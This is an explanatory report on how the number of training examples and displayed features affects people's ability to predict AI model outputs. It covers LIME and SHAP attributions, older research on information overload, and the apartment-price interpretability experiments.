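# How the number of examples and the number of displayed features affect people's understanding of an AI model

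## What it means to understand a model, and what the experiments vary

Explainable AI is research on making the decisions of AI models understandable to people. A common way to test whether someone understands a model is to show them a case and ask what the model will decide. How well people do depends partly on how many of the model's earlier decisions they have studied and partly on how much information each screen shows.

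*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) used a wine-classification task to study how people reason with explanations of AI decisions. An AI model labels a red wine "Type 1" or "Type 2" based on five attributes, which many papers call features. A wine might have 0.38 grams of acetic acid per litre (the "vinegar taint"), 10 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per litre, a pH of 3.1, 0.58 grams of sulphates per litre and 12 per cent alcohol. The types are grades of quality, given neutral names so that a phrase like "low-quality wine" does not influence participants' answers. A participant looks at the five values and says which type the model will output.

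Researchers call this task forward simulation. The name comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which proposed giving people an input and an explanation and asking them for the model's output, "regardless of the true output". Correctness is the share of a person's answers that match the model's output. Before the test, the person usually studies some training instances, which are wines shown with the model's output. The term does not refer to the data the model learned from, which the person never has to see.

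The phrase about the true output matters because people can often predict a model's answers without understanding the model. The wine model in CoAX labels about 79 per cent of wines correctly. On an ordinary sample, a taster who knew the true type of every wine and answered accordingly would agree with the model 79 per cent of the time, despite having learned nothing about it and missing every one of its mistakes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this problem by choosing test cases so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. The taster would then score 50 per cent, the same as someone tossing a coin. Bin Rawshan and colleagues instead picked subjects on which most people have few prior opinions, which helps but does not rule the problem out.

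Forward simulation captures only part of what "understanding" means in everyday speech. A person might predict the model well from a rough rule of thumb and have no idea why it works. Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose a related task, counterfactual simulation, in which people say what must change about a case for the model to give a different output. Neither task measures whether people trust the model sensibly or make better decisions with its help. Forward simulation is still used despite these limits, and *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) gives a good reason for it: the task tests both whether an explanation is faithful to the model and whether people can make sense of it. However, a low score does not show which of the two went wrong.

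### The same wine on three screens

Participants in a forward simulation experiment may see only the attribute values, with no explanation. An importance display adds a score for how much each attribute mattered to this one prediction. An attribution display also shows whether each attribute pushed the prediction towards Type 1 or Type 2. The table gives all three for the wine above. The attribute values come from the CoAX materials, but the scores, which are in units of probability, are invented for illustration. The model starts from a 0.50 probability of Type 2 and ends at 0.72, so it outputs Type 2.

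| Attribute | Value (all that appears with no explanation) | Importance display (invented scores) | Attribution display (invented scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar taint | 0.38 g/L | 0 | 0.10 towards Type 1 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 10 mg/L | 0.02 | 0.02 towards Type 2 |
| pH | 3.1 | 0 | 0.05 towards Type 1 |
| Sulphates | 0.58 g/L | 0.05 | 0.05 towards Type 2 |
| Alcohol | 12% | 0.30 | 0.30 towards Type 2 |

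Without an explanation, people can rely only on what they remember from the training instances. Someone who remembers that the model mostly classified strong wines as Type 2 will guess Type 2 here, but someone who was watching the pH may guess differently. The screen has no information that would help them notice the mistake.

With the importance display, the reader can work out that alcohol dominated this decision, but not which type it supported. A wine that the model labels Type 1 because it is weak could produce the same scores. To get from "alcohol mattered" to "Type 2", the reader still has to remember what the model did with other strong wines. In CoAX, Bin Rawshan and colleagues make the importance display by setting negative attribution scores, those that count against the model's prediction, to zero. Vinegar taint therefore looks irrelevant, although it was the second-strongest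 influence on the outcome. Dropping only the sign of each score would have left vinegar taint at 0.10. The two CoAX displays therefore differ in two ways, because the importance display lacks both the directions and the opposing evidence. Either difference could cause a gap in correctness between them.

The attribution display turns the task into addition. The scores towards Type 2 come to 0.37 and the scores towards Type 1 come to 0.15, so the answer is Type 2. A person who had never studied a single training instance could get this right. (The real CoAX screens have bars instead of numbers, so participants compare lengths by eye, but the principle is the same.)

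### Where the scores come from

The scores in such displays come from separate software that probes the model from outside, and the two most popular methods are LIME and SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered versions of the case and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, with the versions closest to the original case counting most, and uses the weights in that sum as the scores. The scores describe the model only for wines similar to this one, and as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, an attribute that matters a great deal there may matter little in general. A person who studies ten explained wines therefore gets ten local descriptions and has to work out the overall pattern alone.

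SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put forward a year later, starts from the output one would expect of the model knowing nothing about the wine. It then reveals the attribute values one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected output. The order can change the answer when attributes interact, so SHAP averages over every possible order, of which there are 120 for five attributes. The scores then add up exactly:

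f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ + φ₄ + φ₅

Here f(x) is the model's output for this wine, φ₀ is the starting value and each other φ is one attribute's score. With the invented numbers, the sum is 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.72. Exact SHAP scores are hard to compute, so in practice software approximates them. LIME in its usual form does not guarantee that its scores add up to the model's output.

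For a model that is a weighted sum of attributes that vary independently, Lundberg and Lee give a formula for an attribute's score, which is its weight times this case's value minus the average value. Suppose (again inventing numbers) that each percentage point of alcohol adds 0.15 to the probability of Type 2 and that the average wine has 10 per cent. A wine at 12 per cent then gets a score of 0.15 × 2 = 0.30, and a wine at 9 per cent gets −0.15. The bars point in opposite directions even though the model and the attribute are the same, so nobody can learn from one explanation that more alcohol makes Type 2 more likely without also looking at the alcohol value beside the bar.

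The starting value can also mislead people. If it had been 0.20 instead of 0.50, the same five scores would have brought the wine to 0.42, and the model would have output Type 1 even though the bars point towards Type 2. Adding up the bars works only if the starting value is near the dividing line or the screen shows it in some form. Hase and Bansal told their participants the starting value of the LIME formula. The CoAX screens have an extra row, "Others", for influences outside the five attributes.

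### Which number of attributes?

"The number of features" can mean three different things, and papers on this subject do not always specify which. It can be the number of attributes the model uses, the number of attribute values shown on the screen, or the number of attributes the explanation covers. In the wine task, all three numbers are five, which makes the difference easy to miss.

Hase and Bansal asked people to predict the output of a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model processes the whole sentence and participants can read all of it, but the LIME explanation covers only five of its words. Raising that limit to ten would lengthen the explanation without changing the model or the sentence. The limit is a LIME setting that Ribeiro and colleagues call K. They suggested that K could be "as big as the user can handle", but they used a constant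 value and left the comparison of different values to future work.

Each of these numbers can affect correctness for its own reasons. A model that uses more attributes is usually harder to predict, regardless of what is displayed. Hiding values that the model still uses deprives people of information they need. Extra rows in an explanation take longer to read, but they may also contain the one influence that decides the case. An experiment that moves from a five-attribute wine model to a nine-attribute one, with nine values and nine scores on the screen, changes all of these numbers at once. If correctness falls, it is hard to tell which change made the task difficult.

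### With the explanation in view, or only in memory

Experiments also differ in whether people can see the explanation during the test. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original proposal, people predict the model's output with the explanation in front of them. Hase and Bansal objected that for many methods this makes the task trivial, because the explanation reveals the answer. LIME explanations, for instance, can include the model's predicted probability. In Hase and Bansal's own forward simulation test, people studied explanations of one set of cases and then predicted the model's outputs on other cases without explanations.

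The objection applies to the attribution display above even when it shows no probability, because anyone who can compare two totals can read off the type. High correctness with that display in view shows that people can use it, but not necessarily that they have learned anything about how the model treats wine. Testing them without the explanation gets closer to measuring that. People tested this way may still have seen explanations earlier. For example, a person may study ten wines with attribution scores beside them, then see only the five values of the eleventh and have to rely on what they remember from the scores. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested their participants both with and without the explanation.

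Which test is more appropriate depends on how people will use the model. If the software will always show an explanation next to each decision, the test with the explanation resembles real use. If people must predict the model's decisions before it runs, or without seeing the explanation, the test without it is the relevant one.

### Overload, and how much a person can hold in mind

In this report, information overload means a fall in performance caused by giving a person more information than they can use. *The role of supplier-induced demand on the occurrence of information overload*, a study of managers' reports, describes the standard picture from cognitive psychology, an inverted-U curve. Decisions get better as information increases, up to a point, and then get worse.

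The evidence for overload is a fall in correctness as explanations cover more attributes. Suppose that people predict the same wine model's outputs for the same wines, with explanations that cover two, five and then nine attributes, and that they are correct 60, 72 and 72 per cent of the time (invented figures). The last four attributes neither helped nor hurt, so correctness levelled off. If the figures were instead 60, 72 and 63, and the drop were too large to put down to chance, it would be reasonable to suspect overload. However, the scores for the extra attributes might instead be inaccurate, and have misled people rather than overloaded them. And if the model itself had changed between conditions, people might have faced a harder problem.

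Asking people whether they feel overwhelmed cannot replace measuring how they perform, because a participant can find a long explanation tiring and still use it to predict the model's output well. The review *Dealing with information overload* also reports conflicting findings when studies include people's own perception of the amount of information, with some linking more information to more overload and others to less.

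Writers who expect overload often cite the limits of working memory, the few items a person can keep in mind at once. The best-known limit, from the psychologist George Miller in 1956, is seven chunks. A chunk is a unit that a person has learned to treat as one item, such as a familiar word. Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and that the real limit averages about four chunks, with a range of three to five, when people cannot rehearse the items or group them into larger ones. Researchers still disagree about the limit. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, list results on both sides and suggest from their own experiments that some of the gap depends on whether one counts only the items in mind or also the mental procedure for dealing with them. None of these numbers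 justifies a rule such as "show at most four attributes", because the wine's five values stay on the screen and nobody has to memorise them. The task strains memory when a person tries to compare those values with half-remembered wines from earlier, and only an experiment can show how many attributes people can manage while doing that.

Some of the experiments used people, and others used simulated participants, which are computer models with settings fitted to human answers. Bin Rawshan and colleagues, who built one such model, treat its results as hypotheses that studies with real people would have to confirm. Both kinds of experiment address how correctness changes as a person studies more training instances, and as the case or the explanation beside it displays more attributes. Either effect may depend on whether people get an importance display, an attribution display or no explanation,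 and on whether they can still see the explanation when they make the prediction.

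## Experiments on information load before explainable AI

The idea that extra information can make people's judgements worse is older than explainable AI. In the 1960s and 1970s, marketing researchers tested it on shoppers, and psychologists tested it on gamblers and clinicians. None of the participants were predicting an AI model's output, so the results do not establish how many attributes an explanation can safely include. But they show how much a finding of overload depends on how researchers score people's answers.

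### Shoppers, brands and facts about brands

In the early 1970s, many consumer advocates and policymakers thought that shoppers would benefit from more product information. Jacoby, Speller and Kohn (1974), in *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, tested this view by varying the number of brands people chose from and the number of facts they got about each brand. They used three levels of each, for nine combinations.

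Unlike forward simulation, choosing a brand has no objectively right answer, so the researchers scored choices against the shopper's own preferences. By this measure, more information led to worse choices. According to Pilli and Mazzon (2016), in *Information overload, choice deferral, and moderating role of need for cognition*, however, satisfaction rose with the number of brands, and people with more facts about each brand were more certain that they had made the best choice. A second experiment, by Jacoby, Speller and Berning (1974), in *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load: Replication and Extension*, involved 192 housewives. Its results "tend to confirm" that there is a limit to how much information consumers can use effectively.

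J. Edward Russo, William Wilkie and John Summers published critical replies the same year. One objection was to how Jacoby's team measured the amount of information. The team multiplied the number of brands by the number of facts per brand, so 4 brands with 12 facts each would count as 48 items, and so would 12 brands with 4 facts each. The critics argued that this total is meaningless because an extra brand and an extra fact affect people differently.

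The more damaging objection is that a lucky guess becomes less likely as brands are added. Someone who picks at random from 4 brands finds the best one 25 per cent of the time, but with 12 brands this falls to about 8 per cent. The share of correct choices would therefore drop even if nobody was overloaded. The table shows how this can affect a result. The shares of correct choices in it are invented, and the other figures are calculated.

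| | 4 brands | 12 brands |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who pick the best brand | 50% | 35% |
| Expected from random picks | 25% | 8.3% |
| Percentage points above random | 25 | 26.7 |
| Share of the possible improvement over random | 33% | 29% |

The last row divides the points above random by the maximum possible gain, which is 75 points with 4 brands and 91.7 with 12. For the same shoppers, the raw figures show much worse results with 12 brands than with 4, the points above random show slightly better results, and the last measure shows slightly worse ones. Russo's reply is titled *More Information Is Better*, and correcting for chance is one way to reach that conclusion from data like Jacoby's.

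This problem largely does not arise in forward simulation. The wine model has two possible outputs however many attributes are shown, so a person who guesses at random always scores about 50 per cent. The problem would return if researchers compared a model that sorts cases into two types with one that sorts them into six. The objection also makes the number of facts per brand the more relevant half of Jacoby's design here, since it most closely matches the number of attributes.

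Naresh Malhotra addressed the dispute in 1982 with an experiment that used up to 25 brands and 25 attributes, and with an analysis that separated their effects. Pilli and Mazzon report that people's choices became less precise when the number of brands rose from 5 to 10, or when the number of attributes rose from 10 to 15. Precision was stable beyond those points. Malhotra got similar results with other measures of choice quality, which makes it harder to attribute the drop to the scoring method.

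This is the best evidence from the period that extra attributes can lower performance. Performance fell somewhere between 10 and 15 attributes, well above the five in the wine task, but choosing among products from a table is too different from predicting a model's output to treat 10 as a limit. Performance then levelled off, which does not fit the inverted-U curve well. The dispute also continued. In the same year, Malhotra published a paper with Arun Jain and Stephen Lagakos that Pilli and Mazzon list among the studies in favour of giving people more information.

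### Information that people can ignore

A long list of attributes burdens people only if they try to use all of it. Grether and Wilde (1984), in *Consumer Choice and Information*, found in a series of experiments that subjects were good at screening out irrelevant information. The quality of their choices depended on the number of "salient" attributes (roughly, those that matter to the decision), not just on how many attributes they were given information about. Grether and Wilde found weak evidence of a form of overload when many attributes were salient and people had information on all of them. In the journal version, *Consumer choice and information* (1983), they accept a little more firmly that overload "clearly can occur", but stress that untrained people can simplify quite complicated decisions.

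If the same holds for AI explanations, the number of rows is a poor measure of how hard a display is to use. An attribution display with nine rows, seven of them close to zero, might be about as easy to use as one with two rows. A display with nine bars of similar length, some pointing in each direction, would be much harder.

Muller (1982), in *The impact of consumer information on brand sales*, tested the effect of information load in two supermarkets. Shelf signs gave different amounts of nutritional information about the brands of several foods, and electronic checkouts recorded what people bought. For some products, shoppers seemed to choose on the basis of the signs, but the amount of information on them made no detectable difference. The response to the signs was also significantly weaker in the second of the two weeks. This counts against overload in ordinary shopping, where people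 can ignore a sign. It is weaker evidence about experiments in which people have to work through every screen. Sales figures also cannot show whether individual shoppers chose well.

Some writers later dismissed overload altogether. The law review article *Information Flooding* (Schulz, 2015) quotes a 1986 paper by Grether and others as finding that "no evidence" supports the view that too much information harms consumers. That claim is too strong, because Malhotra's experiment is evidence, even if one considers it weak or artificial, and Grether's own work with Wilde had found a hint of the same effect.

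### Handicappers with 5, 10, 20 or 40 items

*Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973), a talk to finance researchers, included results from eight expert handicappers, who predict horse races from the horses' past performances. Races have winners, so the study avoided the problem of defining a correct choice. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes the method in full in *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999).

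Each handicapper looked at a list of 88 variables, such as the weight a horse would carry, the jockey's record and the number of days since the last race. They chose the 5 they would want if they could have only 5, then did the same for 10, 20 and 40. They then received data on 40 past races, with anything that could identify the horses removed. For each race, they ranked the top five horses four times, first with their 5 chosen variables, then with 10, 20 and 40, and stated how confident they were each time.

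On average, the eight handicappers predicted winners as well with 5 variables as with 40. ASPI, an Australian defence think tank, puts their accuracy with few variables at between 15 and 20 per cent. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy at first, but all eight grew steadily more confident with each addition of variables.

Accuracy levelled off for the group as a whole, but individual results varied. Three handicappers got worse with more information, two got better and three stayed about the same. A handicapper with 17 per cent accuracy picks about seven winners in 40 races, so picking two fewer would lower the figure by five percentage points. Differences of that size between individuals could easily be chance, so the three declines are weak evidence of overload.

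Extra information did make the handicappers less consistent on the races they judged twice. This was true whether Slovic counted changes to the predicted winner, changes anywhere in the top five or the total distance that horses moved in the rankings, according to his figures in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), a blog post that reprints this part of the talk. A test that presents each case only once would miss this inconsistency.

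Slovic's design was almost bound to make the later variables look useless. The handicappers had themselves picked the five variables they considered most valuable, and many of the other 35 probably repeated information in those five. The study does not show what happens when the sixth variable decides the outcome. Every handicapper also saw the smallest set first and the largest last, so some of the added confidence might have come from thinking about the same race for the fourth time.

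The Center for the Study of Intelligence describes the same pattern in an experiment by Stuart Oskamp. Thirty-two psychologists read a man's case file in four parts and answered the same 25 questions about his personality after each part. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy barely changed.

One possible reason is that experts do not use most of the information in front of them. In another study, stock market analysts predicted the long-term growth of 50 securities and then explained how much weight they had given to each piece of information. In at least eight studies of this type, a statistical model fitted to people's actual decisions described those decisions better than their own explanations did. People tend to rely on a few major variables while believing that they take many into account. Adding an attribute to a display may therefore change how people explain their reasoning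 without changing their answers.

### Learning which cues matter

Handicappers know what to look for before the experiment begins, and shoppers who do not care about salt can skip the salt content. But people who are new to the wine model cannot ignore the irrelevant attributes until they have learned which ones they are.

Experiments on multiple-cue learning are the closest older match to this situation. A participant sees a case described by several cues, predicts the outcome, learns the right answer and moves on to the next case. The cues correspond to attributes and the cases to training instances. The main difference is that outcomes in these experiments usually contain random error, so even someone who knew the rule perfectly would make mistakes, whereas the wine model always gives the same output for the same five values.

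By the early 1970s, psychologists had found that people can learn to use cues with a linear effect, where each extra unit adds the same amount to the outcome. People are slow to learn curved relationships, especially if they aren't told to expect them. They also have trouble with overlapping cues, such as two measurements that usually rise and fall together, which they tend to treat as separate evidence.

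Telling people the right answer after each practice case was not a very effective way to teach them the rule. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied why, and found that people form a hypothesis about the rule, usually starting with "more of this means more of that", and drop it when a case contradicts it. In a task with random error, every rule eventually fails on some case. Brehmer's participants kept looking for a rule that fit every case, switched often, and returned to rules they had already rejected. Even people who had been told the correct rule applied it inconsistently. If a model has no randomness, a contradiction is real evidence against a rule, so additional cases should be more useful. But some of the model's behavior will still look random to a person who considers only two of the five attributes.

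The names of the cues matter as well, because a badly chosen name can mislead people even when the cases contain enough information to correct them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave their wine types neutral names, but "vinegar taint" still sounds like a flaw.

Irrelevant cues cause trouble even for a learner with a perfect memory, because some of them will match the outcomes by luck. Suppose that an attribute is either high or low, with equal chances, and has no connection to whether the model outputs Type 1 or Type 2. Over 10 training instances, the chance that it lines up with the output at least 8 times, in one direction or the other, is

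2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 11%

where 45, 10 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get exactly 8, 9 and 10 matches. With four irrelevant attributes that vary independently, the chance that at least one looks this convincing is 1 − 0.89⁴, or about 37 per cent. With nine it is about 65 per cent. After 40 training instances, the chance that any of the nine still matches 80 per cent of the time is below 0.2 per cent.

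By this reasoning, irrelevant attributes should do the most harm to people who have studied only a few cases, and the harm should fade with practice. This prediction comes from a probability calculation, not from observing people. People forget cases and switch rules, and would probably need more than 40 instances to get the full benefit. An importance display offers a shortcut because it shows which attributes mattered little to each decision. Grether and Wilde's subjects could screen out information they did not need, and such a display might let beginners do the same.

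### Accuracy, satisfaction and putting off a choice

Much of the later research moved away from studying attributes and accuracy. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments on "choice overload", the idea that having more options makes people less satisfied or less willing to choose. The average effect was about zero. Some experiments had found strong effects, but the researchers "could not identify sufficient conditions" for predicting when one would occur, according to *Too many choices?* (2010), a University of Chicago news release. This is a good reason to distrust any single striking result about overload. It doesn't show that long explanations are harmless, because it concerns the number of options rather than the length of an explanation, and because people can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

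Pilli and Mazzon's own experiment varied the numbers of options and attributes separately, with three levels of each, and measured how often people put off choosing. They found effects of information load, and the effects of options differed from those of attributes, as Jacoby's critics had predicted. The effects also depended on need for cognition, a personality trait that is roughly how much a person enjoys thinking hard. However, putting off a decision is sometimes sensible, and participants in a forward simulation test usually have to give an answer.

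The evidence that more attributes can make people less accurate comes mainly from Malhotra's results above 10 attributes, with weak support from Grether and Wilde when many attributes matter at once. Accuracy usually stays flat when people can recognise what is irrelevant, or when the extra items add little to those they already have. Questionnaires would not have revealed either outcome, because Jacoby's shoppers felt surer as their choices got worse, and Slovic's handicappers felt surer while their predictions did not improve.

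## The apartment-price experiments: two features against eight

Jacoby's shoppers and Slovic's handicappers made their own judgements rather than predicting a model's. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied how many attributes people can handle when they predict a model's output, a task called forward simulation. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, most of whom estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The team first posted the paper in 2018 and published it in 2021 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

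The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data. But their main evidence that eight attributes can be too many comes from a pattern they noticed afterwards.

### Four ways to present a model

The apartments were on New York's Upper West Side. Each had eight attributes: square footage, number of bedrooms, number of bathrooms, total rooms, maintenance fee, days on the market, distance from the subway, and distance from a school. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies attributes by fixed weights, called coefficients, and adds the results.

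Some participants had a model that used only bathrooms and square footage, and others had a model that used all eight attributes. Within each group, some people could see the coefficients, and the rest saw a box labelled "model" with arrows leading into it from the attributes it used. This 2 × 2 design gave four conditions, and a fifth group had no model.

All eight attribute values were on the screen in every condition, and the predicted prices were the same. To make the prices match, the researchers gave both models the same constant and the same coefficients for bathrooms and square footage, then fitted the other six coefficients of the eight-feature model. They rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose apartments on which the two models agreed, except for one deliberately odd apartment described below. Each model explained 82 per cent of the variation in prices.

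Any difference between the groups here has to come from how the researchers presented the model, unlike in a comparison of a five-attribute wine model with a nine-attribute one.

The team recruited 1,250 participants in the United States for Experiment 1 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each condition had between 247 and 256 people. Participants who had a model began with ten training instances. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, estimated the sale price and then learned what the apartment had sold for.

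For each of twelve new apartments in the test, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. Seeing the prediction after each guess let them keep learning during the test. Participants who were shown the model's coefficients could use them while guessing. Everyone studied the same number of training examples, so the experiment cannot show the effect of studying more.

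### Working out one price

The instructions for the two-feature model were simple. Each bathroom adds $350,000, each square foot adds $1,000, and the model then subtracts an "adjustment factor" of $260,000. One test apartment had one bathroom and 925 square feet:

350,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 925 − 260,000 = $1,015,000

The model's prediction on the screen was therefore $1.0 million. The eight-feature model uses the same sum and six more multiplications, all shown in the table for this apartment. The last six coefficients were calculated from the lists of apartments and predicted prices that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provide, and they reproduce all 24 listed eight-feature prices exactly.

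| Attribute | Value | Coefficient | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 1 | $350,000 each | +$350,000 |
| Square footage | 925 | $1,000 per square foot | +$925,000 |
| Adjustment factor | | | −$260,000 |
| **Two-feature prediction** | | | **$1,015,000** |
| Bedrooms | 1 | $90,000 each | +$90,000 |
| Total rooms | 3 | −$25,000 each | −$75,000 |
| Days on the market | 80 | −$200 per day | −$16,000 |
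| Maintenance fee | $954 | −$110 per dollar | −$104,940 |
| Distance from the subway | 0.173 miles | $100,000 per mile | +$17,300 |
| Distance from a school | 0.312 miles | $100,000 per mile | +$31,200 |
| **Eight-feature prediction** | | | **$957,560** |

Some of the six extra attributes have large effects, but these mostly cancel out. Together they lower this apartment's price by $57,440, and the prediction still rounds to $1.0 million. Across the ten ordinary test apartments, the six attributes never change the price by more than about $75,000.

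People with eight visible coefficients could therefore have ignored six of them. They would have missed the rounded predictions by about $27,000 on average if they had used only bathrooms, square footage and the adjustment factor. With the full calculation, the average error would have been slightly larger, about $31,000, because of the rounding. Just multiplying the square footage by $1,000 would have given an average error of only $188,000.

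But participants had no easy way to know this. A coefficient of $100,000 per mile looks more important than it is when every apartment is within a quarter of a mile of the subway. An attribution display would have made this much easier to see, because the multiplication is already done.

### Predicting the model

The researchers measured simulation error, the difference in dollars between the model's prediction and a participant's guess of it. Lower is better, and unlike a right-or-wrong score, this measure separates near misses from large errors. The table shows the averages Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report for the ten ordinary apartments. Experiment 2 repeated Experiment 1 with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, to check whether unfamiliar New York prices had affected the results.

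| Model | Simulation error, Experiment 1 | Simulation error, Experiment 2 | Gap between own estimate and model's, Experiment 1 | Error in own estimate of sale price, Experiment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $12,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $26,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $20,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
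| Eight features, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $22,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | | $331,000 |

The visible two-feature model was the easiest to predict, as the researchers had expected. Its advantage over the other three conditions was about twelve times the standard error in Experiment 1 (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001) and ten times in Experiment 2 (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001). An average error of $132,000 is far more than careful arithmetic would produce, so many people were probably estimating roughly or guessing. All four groups learned something about the model, since answering "$1.2 million" every time would have given an average error of $390,000.

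The visible eight-feature model was the hardest to predict. In both experiments, participants' simulation error for this model was well above that of the other three conditions combined (t(994) = 7.96 and t(594) = 7.23, both p < 0.001). The researchers did not preregister this comparison. They ran it after their later experiments led them to suspect overload and the graphs suggested that this group did badly.

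The comparison also overstates the evidence for overload. The average of the other three conditions includes the visible two-feature model, which was unusually easy, so the eight-feature group would compare poorly with that average even if seeing the coefficients had done no harm.

Comparing the two eight-feature conditions is more informative. Both groups had the same model and attribute values, but one group also had the coefficients, which are all anyone needs to calculate the model's prediction. That group did worse, by $22,000 in Experiment 1 and by about $4,000 in Experiment 2. The published averages and test statistics imply standard errors of roughly $10,000 and $1,300, so the gaps are about two and three standard errors wide. This is fairly good evidence that people predicted the model's output worse with eight coefficients than with none, although nobody planned the comparison in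 advance.

This fits the definition of information overload, because adding accurate information lowered performance, but it does not show why. People with hidden coefficients could only compare each apartment with the ones they had already seen, which worked fairly well. People with eight coefficients may have made mistakes in the sum or given up halfway. On average, they did worse than they would have by multiplying the square footage by $1,000, which was shown on their screens.

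The particular coefficients might also be to blame. In the eight-feature model, an extra room lowers the price, and so does being closer to the subway. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention that the negative coefficient for rooms may have confused people or looked like an error. It is negative because the number of rooms overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The model might have been easier to use if all eight coefficients had the expected signs.

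When the coefficients were hidden, going from two features to eight raised the error by $33,000, compared with $129,000 when they were visible. The hidden-coefficient screens differed only in which attributes had arrows leading to the model. So just knowing that six attributes are irrelevant seems to help people a little, as one would expect if irrelevant attributes distract beginners. The gap was smaller and less certain in Experiment 2.

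### Following the model

The researchers also expected people to stay closer to the model's prices with the visible two-feature model than with the hidden eight-feature one. They found no significant difference in Experiment 1 (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5) or Experiment 2 (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.63).

People would have predicted the sale prices of the ordinary apartments more accurately if they had followed the model. Its predictions were off by about $180,000 on average, while those of people who had its help were off by $232,000 to $248,000. People with the model's help still did much better than people without a model.

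People with the visible eight-feature model deviated most from its predictions and made the least accurate price estimates. These differences were statistically significant in both experiments, but again the researchers had not planned the comparisons, and the effects were small. The largest gap in accuracy between any two model conditions in Experiment 1 was about $16,000, or roughly 1 per cent of the average price.

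Experiment 3, with 1,000 new participants, measured reliance on the model differently. People estimated each price on their own, then saw the model's prediction and could revise their estimate. "Weight of advice" is the size of the revision divided by the distance between the first estimate and the model's prediction. If someone starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.2 million, the weight of advice is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

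The preregistered comparison again showed no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.21). Labelling the model a "Human Expert" made no detectable difference either.

However, this comparison misses a result in an appendix to an earlier version of the paper by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Across the two- and eight-feature models combined, people gave more weight to the advice when they could see the coefficients (F(1, 818) = 10.47, p = 0.001). But in Experiment 1, people who could see the coefficients strayed slightly further from the model (F(1, 994) = 5.83, p = 0.016). The two measures are not identical, but together the results give little reason to think that showing coefficients reliably makes people follow a model more or less. The number of features had no significant effect on either measure.

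### One bedroom, three bathrooms

The last two apartments in the test were there to see whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. Since the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, it overprices small apartments with many of them. "Apartment 12" had one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet:

350,000 × 3 + 1,000 × 726 − 260,000 = $1,516,000

The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no sale price, but they were confident $1.5 million was too high. They took a large gap between a participant's estimate and the model's as a sign that the participant had noticed the problem and corrected for it.

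In Experiment 1, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003), although the researchers' intuition was that seeing them would help people catch the mistake. The same thing happened in Experiment 2 (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). The average estimate in Experiment 1 was $1.48 million with the visible two-feature model and between $1.25 million and $1.38 million in the other three conditions.

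The results for "apartment 11" are less clear. This real apartment had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, and it sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million and the eight-feature model about $1.1 million. It is the only apartment for which the two models' rounded predictions differ.

In Experiment 1, the four groups with a model did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from its prediction. Yet people who could see the model's coefficients were significantly less accurate about the sale price (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001). If everyone had guessed between the sale price and the model's prediction, those further from one would have been closer to the other, so both results can hold only if a fair number of people guessed outside that range. People without a model made the best estimates for this apartment.

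In Experiment 3, the disadvantage of visible coefficients disappeared. The researchers found no significant difference between visible and hidden coefficients for apartment 11 (t(798) = −0.96, p = 0.34) or apartment 12 (t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.85).

The main change in the procedure was that participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw the model. The researchers chose this order after a small pilot in which people estimated one apartment's price, saw the model and its prediction, and then moved on to the next apartment. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients soon began to make first estimates close to the predictions they had not yet seen (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). They had apparently remembered the two coefficients and applied them to new apartments. This interfered with measuring advice-taking, but it suggests that people can learn a short formula from a display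 and use it when the display is gone.

### Overload or anchoring?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why visible coefficients made people worse at catching mistakes in Experiments 1 and 2 but not in Experiment 3.

One possible explanation was information overload. With so many numbers on the screen, people might not have noticed that an apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom. They had a better chance of noticing in Experiment 3, because they had already looked at each apartment without the model. By overload, the researchers meant overload of visual attention, which they explicitly distinguished from the limits of working memory.

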